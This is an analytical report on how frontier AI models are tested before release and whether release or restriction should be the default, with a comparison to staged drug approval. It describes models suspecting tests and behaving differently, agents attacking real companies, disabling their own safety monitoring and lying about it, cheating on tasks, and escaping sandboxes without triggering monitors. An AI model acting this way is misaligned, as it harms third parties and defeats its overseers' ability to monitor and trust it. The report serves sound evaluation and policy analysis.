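| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
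| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European figure, since METR first got access four weeks before release. The list covers only disclosed periods, so other testers may have had longer. It ends in April 2026, and METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give a duration.

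More days of testing would do little to solve the sampling problem, because a developer can generate millions of test replies once a test exists. Designing the test takes time, though. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop. Testers also need time to repeat their attacks after the developer has fixed what they found. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix had worked.

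Even a well-designed test can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might only have become better at avoiding detection. Whether that had happened would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", according to METR, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

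## Whether a model and its users behave in a trial as they do after release

A developer may learn little about general release even from a trial of a billion requests, because the trial's statistics apply only to the same model, in the same product, doing the same work for the same kind of people, and most of this changes at release. The model may also detect that it is in a trial and behave differently.

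### What changes at release

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, it moved its tests of political bias and users' wellbeing to an appendix of the system card, because ordinary conversation mattered less with so few users. That was sensible for the trial, but security engineers' months of work with the model provide almost no evidence of how a similar model treats a lonely teenager.

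Public users may also give a model longer tasks and more tools. In one hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target, as instructed. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead, downloading users' data and deleting an account. A 1,000-action version of the exercise would have ended before this happened. Anthropic described the case in an assessment of four such incidents and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together.

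Safeguards also change. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, since a more precise classifier can let through harmless requests without letting through dangerous ones. But results from 5.1's classifiers can't establish it. Pogorelec also notes that business customers outside the cybersecurity vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. A trial in which vetted users work with the model on its own would not cover these customers.

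Sometimes testers don't have the final network. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch, and elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Anthropic often uses a version without safeguards in its own tests of dangerous abilities, so they show what the network can do rather than how the public product will behave.

### Models that suspect a test

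Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test and then misbehave after release. Researchers look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They also look in its internal activity, because models don't write down everything that affects their choices.

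In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest recent figure (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

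A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains a stricter measure that Anthropic has. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript scores 6 or more only if signs of test awareness connect to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

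In April, Mythos Preview had privately considered in about 29% of transcripts that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Mythos Preview's suspicion was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great autonomy, and stumbling on unethical conduct. The institute's finding is more worrying than the overall rate because those scenarios matter most for loss of control, and a developer most needs reliable results from them.

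cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects a choice but offers little on the direction or size of the effect. If suspicion makes a model more careful, tests make it look safer than it is. If suspicion makes it less careful, they make it look more dangerous.

### What a lower rate of misbehaviour shows

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In November, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

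Arithmetic shows why. If a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, then

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in nearly all of the sandbox scenarios, its overall violation rate of 3.1% would be very weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its work is real. Suppose it suspected a test in 96% of them, the figure from AISI's separate test. Its violation rate in the other 4% could then be anywhere from zero, if no violations happened there, to about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4), if all of them did.

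Growing suspicion alone could produce the whole improvement. Suppose a model breaks the rules half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test in 22% of scenarios, it would break the rules in 39% of them. A later version that suspected a test in 94% of scenarios would break the rules in 3%, although it would behave just as badly in real use.

Awareness of being tested probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. On Anthropic's stricter measure, awareness rose only from 32% to 43% across the four models, and Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox as Mythos 5.2 while showing less awareness. But the awareness scores come from different tests, and cheema gives none for Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude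 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model took at least part of the situation to be fake. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tries to provoke misbehaviour. It also warns that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use.

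In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing misconduct in a test just because the model correctly thought the test was fake. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that attacks a real company's network because it mistakes it for an exercise does real damage. When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of danger than its good behaviour is of safety.

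Developers can get a more useful answer by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this by replaying the moments around Opus 4.7's attack on the real company. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), but a banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. If developers published comparisons like this for every new model, outsiders would know how much to discount a good score.

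### A prediction that failed

Mythos 5 is the clearest recent case in which later events contradicted a developer's assessment. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. The system card did mention that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it knew these were transgressions.

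In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. A fourth emerged in August. In the worst incident, a configuration error connected Mythos 5 to the internet during a hacking exercise. The model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

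AISI (2026) reports that in its own tests the same month, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Red Sky Alliance reports that AISI logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm and cautioned that this was a count rather than a rate. In both organisations' tests the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence about the network than about Fable 5.

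They still show that the June assessment missed severe misalignment. In a simulated exercise Anthropic later built, Mythos 5 caused severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8 (82% against 39%), though the audit had rated the two as similar. Anthropic concedes that its audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audit had not included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

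Feedback from users may have made things worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One got extra training that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The other didn't get this training, and was also discouraged from asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within normal variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version, and now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake.

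In any trial with willing users, people notice at once when a model is lazy or asks too many questions, but they rarely see it do something reckless. The trial will therefore favour the more convenient version, even if it is more reckless, unless the tests for recklessness are very sensitive.

### Tests that no longer give clear answers

Anthropic cited unclear test results when it rewrote its policy in February, and it still had this problem in April. Mythos Preview scored so high on "many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations" that they could no longer measure its limits. The company turned to trends in earlier results, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and to reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective. It concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier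 model.

Late in its testing, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning. The company was not confident that it had found all such problems. These disclosures weaken its conclusion in the same document that catastrophic risk remained low.

Outside testers have the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably still couldn't fully and reliably automate long research projects, but it based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic. A test that a model has saturated can still prove that the model has an ability, but it can't rule out a more dangerous one.

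Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds ultimately depend on "vibes", although he thinks most of them are good. On biology, he agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the next threshold but wants to know what result would have crossed it. He rejects the company's finding that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. When a decision depends on judgement, informed people can disagree about the same results, and a trial gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

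High scores can also hide unreliable performance. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They chose the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the 14% failure rate doesn't apply to everyday work.

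Once a model is released, the danger from misuse depends on its best performance, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, while the danger from accidents depends on its worst, because one bad action can outweigh many good ones. METR found that Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model METR had tested could do, but still occasionally misread subtle instructions. A trial can also miss weaknesses that don't come up in its users' work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the Google study, so 20 companies using a model mainly to write code might never encounter its most common mistakes.

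### Which of OpenAI's failures a trial could have shown

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face is the best known. In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

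*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Could a trial have shown it? |
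|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | An unreleased model | Yes, if testers gave the model an impossible task and a simulated outside target |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | A live outside system | Partly: a mock portal could test willingness, but testers would have to think of it |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI's internal work | Yes, in a long internal pilot with real permissions and independent logs |
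| GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | Public use of ChatGPT | Yes: OpenAI's simulation predicted it, though at far too low a rate |

The cases in the first three rows required an agent with real access and a difficult or ambiguous task, but not millions of users. For the developer to learn anything from them, someone also had to check the logs. An internal pilot can meet all these conditions before any customer has the model, but a trial in which outside partners ask questions and review the answers would probably have missed these cases.

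Anthropic later built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore separate a badly trained model from a better one. The production models' results are weaker evidence that those models are safe, because Mythos 5 also passed.

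OpenAI's list can't show which failures are most common after release. A company can search its own agents' logs more thoroughly than its customers' private work, and it chooses which cases to publish.

### Where trial evidence carries over

The best evidence that pre-release results predict later behaviour comes from OpenAI's simulations based on past ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour on a logarithmic scale, so the method is good at telling common problems from rare ones. The correlation doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate, because forecasts that were all ten times too low would still correlate perfectly.

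Predicting how a problem's rate will change from one model to the next is a harder test of the simulation, and developers most need to forecast the large changes. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was a better forecast than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 categories. It was also better than tests on deliberately difficult prompts in all four categories where Williams and colleagues could compare them. Where rates changed less, the simulation beat the previous model's rate in only 3 of 9 categories and the difficult prompts in only 2 of 5.

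Williams and colleagues can also separate two causes of error. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of public use, so any remaining error came from the artificial setting, such as tools that didn't work as they do in the live product. Their actual forecast used conversations with the older GPT-5.2, so it also contained errors from changes in what people asked. A developer that knows which error is larger can decide whether to make the setting more realistic or collect newer conversations.

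A more realistic test may also be harder for a model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by having other AI agents look for misbehaviour.

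The incidents partly support this view. Once Anthropic and AISI knew what to look for, both reproduced Mythos 5's misconduct in simulations. Harmful runs were so frequent in Anthropic's simulations that ten tries would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Anthropic failed in June mainly because it had not thought of these scenarios, and it has since made them a standard part of its tests before release. The added tests are more useful for catching the same failure in later models than for catching new kinds of failure.

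Making tests more realistic can be dangerous, though. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and some of the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The changes were necessary, but a more closed environment is less like the world the model will work in.

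A released product is sometimes safer than the tests suggest because it differs from the trial version. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate filter in its coding product would have stopped two of them. But one of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which is a reason to test each safeguard rather than assume that having several is enough.

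Usage data from a gradual release can reveal problems that simulations miss, as long as the developer measures the right things. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company that deploys it, but not whether users can check its answers or who has to repair its mistakes. The paper recommends standard measures of both, which would also make different companies' trials comparable.

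A gradual release also depends on monitors that detect misbehaviour, and AISI's December results suggest that detection is getting harder. Testers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Because testers used a pre-release version without safeguards and told it to escape, the results measure its ability to escape undetected rather than its inclination to try.

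The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than expected. A developer that widens access in stages therefore has to retest its monitors with each new model.

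## Whether release or restriction should be the default when evidence is inconclusive

METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and a result like that gives no clear reason either to release a model or to hold it back. Whoever decides may then release a model that turns out to be too harmful (a false approval) or hold back one that would have been acceptable (a false rejection). Better evidence makes both errors less common. Without it, a stricter standard prevents some false approvals but causes more false rejections.

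When a trial doesn't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous, the default determines whether it is released. The model goes to general release if the rule is to release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous, but not if the rule is to withhold it until someone shows that it is safe. Trials of frontier models are now so often inconclusive that the default may determine more outcomes than the evidence does.

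Europe and California let a developer release a model without waiting for an official's decision, and Anthropic's draft bill would make the government prove its case to a judge, so all three favour release. The MONITOR Act would make restriction the default. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for "earnest consideration" of the same approach, known as approval regulation, in which a company may sell a product only with a licence that depends on required experiments. It also listed groundwork that governments should lay first.

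False approvals are easier to notice than false rejections. An attack has victims, and investigators may trace it to a model. After a false rejection, nobody can point to the software flaw that a hospital would have fixed with the model. A count of known disasters will therefore make restriction look better than it is.

### What a month's delay can buy

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe flaw, and the flaw would do 500 units of harm if the developer released the model today. The expected harm is 5% of 500, or 25 units. Another month of testing would cost 10 units, because people get the model's benefits later. If the extra month finds and fixes the flaw with probability q, the average saving is

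q × 0.05 × 500 = 25q

A trial that costs 10 units is worthwhile only if q is above the break-even point of 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. With q = 0.6 it saves 15 units, but with q = 0.3 it saves only 7.5.

Uncertainty about whether a model is safe is not enough to justify delaying its general release. Someone also has to explain what another month of limited trial is likely to reveal. If 20 companies each send 1,000 requests a day for 30 days, a flaw that affects one request in a million has about a 45% chance of showing up. That is barely enough to justify the delay, and only if somebody notices the failure and the developer can fix it. The trial would have almost no chance of revealing a flaw that only attackers would look for, so the developer would do better to spend the month on red-teaming.

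A second month of the same testing is worth less. Suppose the first month had a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw and found nothing. The chance that the model has the flaw falls from 5% to about 2%, and the expected harm falls to about 10 units. Another month would save about 6 units but still lose 10. Repeating the same trial therefore can't justify holding a model back indefinitely, though a new kind of test might justify a further delay.

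Much of the disagreement about defaults is about the 5% chance of a flaw, which nobody can measure well. If the chance were 2%, even a perfect trial would save only the 10 units it costs. If it were 20%, a trial would break even with just a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Someone who thinks these two figures equally likely should use their average, 11%, at which a trial needs about an 18% chance of finding the flaw to break even. Being unsure how dangerous a model is can therefore be a reason to wait, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

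The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that bears all of the loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm would compare 10 units with 2.5, so it would never wait.

### The case for release by default

The public finds faults that trials miss. Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards that the bug bounty had missed, and Anthropic closed almost all of it within weeks. Relying on the public to find faults works well when the first people to find a fault report it, but badly when they are criminals or when exploiting the fault once is enough to do most of the damage.

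Wide release also reaches people whom no company would have thought to invite to a trial. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are real benefits of open models, but the farmers' model is small enough to fit on a phone, so the examples are of little help in estimating what people would lose if a frontier model were held back for a month. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies specifically examine the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. The 10 units in the example are therefore nearly as hard to measure as the 5%.

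Restricted access gives an advantage to those who have it, though the advantage can be brief. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only vetted organisations can use the Mythos models, and the US government has had a say in which ones. Large software companies with contacts in Washington are well placed to get access, but a small hospital abroad is not, even though criminals may attack it too.

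Defenders can also need a capable model at short notice. When OpenAI's unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Papadatos is probably right about most hospitals. Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, so its experience is better evidence that open access helps skilled defenders than that it helps everyone.

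The other main argument for release is that restriction achieves little if attackers will soon get the same ability elsewhere. This argument is weaker the longer they would have to wait.

### How far open-weight models trail

In general ability, the best open-weight models are three to four months behind public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the average gap at four months.

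The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The gap in cyber ability matters most for models like Mythos, and it seems to be wider than the gap in general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the cyber gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported a gap of 6–7 months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some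 scores come from only a few tests.

Kimi K3 shows that a general score can mislead about a specific ability. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights. But in a joint British and American assessment of its cyber ability, it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A developer that released a dangerous model in July on the grounds that China already had an equivalent would have been wrong about hacking ability.

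Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better at hacking. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone can now download a model that, on these tests, attacks networks about as well as one that Anthropic gave only to vetted partners in June. Restricting Mythos 5 kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months. The risk of cyberattacks is now a much weaker reason to keep Mythos 5 restricted, but the same isn't true of Mythos 5.2.

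Restricting closed models does not slow open ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework so far does not cover open-source models.

### The case for restriction by default

Some harms can't be undone. A company can compensate customers for a month without a product, but nobody can bring back people who died in an epidemic. Even a very small probability of the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million units of harm is an expected loss of 100 units, four times the loss in the example. This is a good reason for caution, but a critic could justify any delay by imagining a large enough disaster, so the critic should still have to say what the delay would find or fix.

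A developer has to block every way through because an attacker needs only one. Attempts can also be very cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times.

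Delay also gives defenders time to repair their systems. In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities, became public about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, but the five-month interval is close to what AISI and Epoch found.

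A weak trial can be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to make repairs. In the worked example, a trial with q = 0.3 saved 7.5 units but lost 10 units through delay. Suppose that during the same month defenders fix enough software to reduce the harm from an undetected flaw by a fifth. This saves another 3.5 units (0.7 × 25 × 0.2), bringing the total saved to 11 and making waiting the better choice.

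But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install a fix. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Defenders who publish fixes faster than they can deliver them may therefore help attackers. A restriction should last until enough users have installed the important updates, which may take longer than finding the flaws.

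The five-month head start for Mythos Preview's partners was also less exclusive than it appears. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores only slightly lower on Epoch's cyber index. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but anyone who got past them would have had much of the same ability.

### What a developer can take back

The right default depends heavily on what a developer can undo if it makes a mistake.

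| What people have | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted service | Withdraw the model, ban users or add safeguards | Damage already done, and attack code or instructions that users have saved |
| A copy of the weights | Warn people and publish a safer version | Any copy of the old one |
| The same ability from other sources | Help defenders prepare | The spread of that ability |

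Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can withdraw hosted access from everyone at once. Being able to do this can make an early release reasonable. In the example, the trial with q = 0.6 is no longer worthwhile if the developer can prevent more than a third of the harm by withdrawing the model quickly. But withdrawal helps little if the developer notices an attack late, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, or if the attack is over within hours.

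For released weights, the full 500 units stay in the calculation, and the trial becomes less useful. Evidence that safeguards work hardly helps the case for release, because users can remove them. The trial has to show that the model is acceptable without them. A developer that waits can still publish next month, but it can't recall the weights once they are out. When the evidence is unclear and the weights would give attackers much more than they can already download, restriction is the better default.

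The answer changes once attackers have a comparable model. If releasing a second one would add 50 units of harm instead of 500, the expected harm is 2.5 units, and the loss from even a perfect month-long trial would be four times the harm it prevented. Continued restriction would then mainly inconvenience legitimate users. But the developer needs evidence about the specific danger. Kimi K3's general scores would have been a poor guide to its hacking ability, and a model's hacking ability is little evidence of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

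Release seems a reasonable default for a hosted model if the developer has tested how quickly it can detect and stop serious misuse, and if the harm would build up slowly enough for the developer to limit it. Without such tests, the developer has no good basis for treating the release as reversible.

### The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

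The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't estimate how many employees agree with them, so her article can't show that this is the majority view. But they report, as AISI found in its own tests, that monitoring is getting harder as models improve. If the models can mislead their monitors, a longer trial with the same monitors might have a very low q.

Some of the employees think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. A middle position is to use future frontier models only inside the companies, which could still sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving everyone access to the models themselves.

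That would make access much more unequal than Glasswing did. If the best models stayed private, a few companies would choose which problems those models worked on in medicine, software and many other fields.

Anthropic replied to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model responsible had never been released. Suppose that, in the worked example, 10 of the 25 units of expected harm come from the model's own misbehaviour while the company's staff use it, and the other 15 come from outside users. Keeping the model internal can then prevent at most 15 units of harm.

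Anthropic's point is correct, but it supports stricter rules on training and internal use rather than release. A model that its own developer struggles to control would probably be more dangerous with millions of users. Anthropic says its responsibility covers both training and internal use. It told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees who spoke to Mills still feared that executives would put profits first.

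Keeping a model entirely internal also gives up one of the main benefits of restriction, which is time for defenders to prepare before open-weight models close the gap with closed ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached today's public scores earlier with private models, so the gap may be longer than outsiders can measure. Hospitals and software makers can't use that extra time unless the companies give them access to the model or find and report the vulnerabilities themselves.

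## What staged approval of drugs, driverless cars and modified crops shows

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide how widely to release a product before anyone knows all of its effects. Many decide in steps, exposing more people only as evidence accumulates. This also lets them favour the company at one step and caution at another.

### How a drug gets to market

A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, though an ethics board must also agree. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in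 several hundred to several thousand patients. The company pays for the trials and hires the doctors who run them. It usually discusses the designs of the main trials with the FDA beforehand, and the agency can halt a trial or inspect a trial site.

The company then applies to sell the drug for a stated use. A trial may begin if the FDA does nothing, but a sale needs the agency's approval. By law, the company must provide substantial evidence that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe enough. FDA doctors and statisticians review the data and often redo the analysis. For a new drug, they aim to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if it is urgent. The company pays a fee of more than $4 million.

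In difficult cases, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. In November 2020, none of the 11 voting members of one committee accepted the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it seven months later because it reduced plaques in the brain. Because the vote was public, everyone could see that the FDA had gone against the committee's advice. By contrast, the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic.

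Even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. An international guideline suggests testing a drug for long-term use on about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them has a particular side effect, the 3/n bound puts its true rate below about 1 in 500, which still allows up to about 2,000 cases among a million patients.

Common harms can be hard to see too. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had taken it. Many of them would have had heart attacks anyway, so researchers needed to compare users with similar people who hadn't taken the drug. AI trials have the same problem when a harm already happens without the model, as fraud and hacking do. Every customer in the GPT-5.6 preview had the model, so there was no comparison group.

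After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can change the drug's label, demand more studies or take it off the market. This follow-up is the weakest part of the system. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of 85 commitments by companies to keep studying newly approved drugs. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted results for another 8. A regulator that approves an AI model on condition that the developer keeps studying it should therefore decide in advance the penalty for breaking that condition.

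### Whether the drug model fits frontier AI

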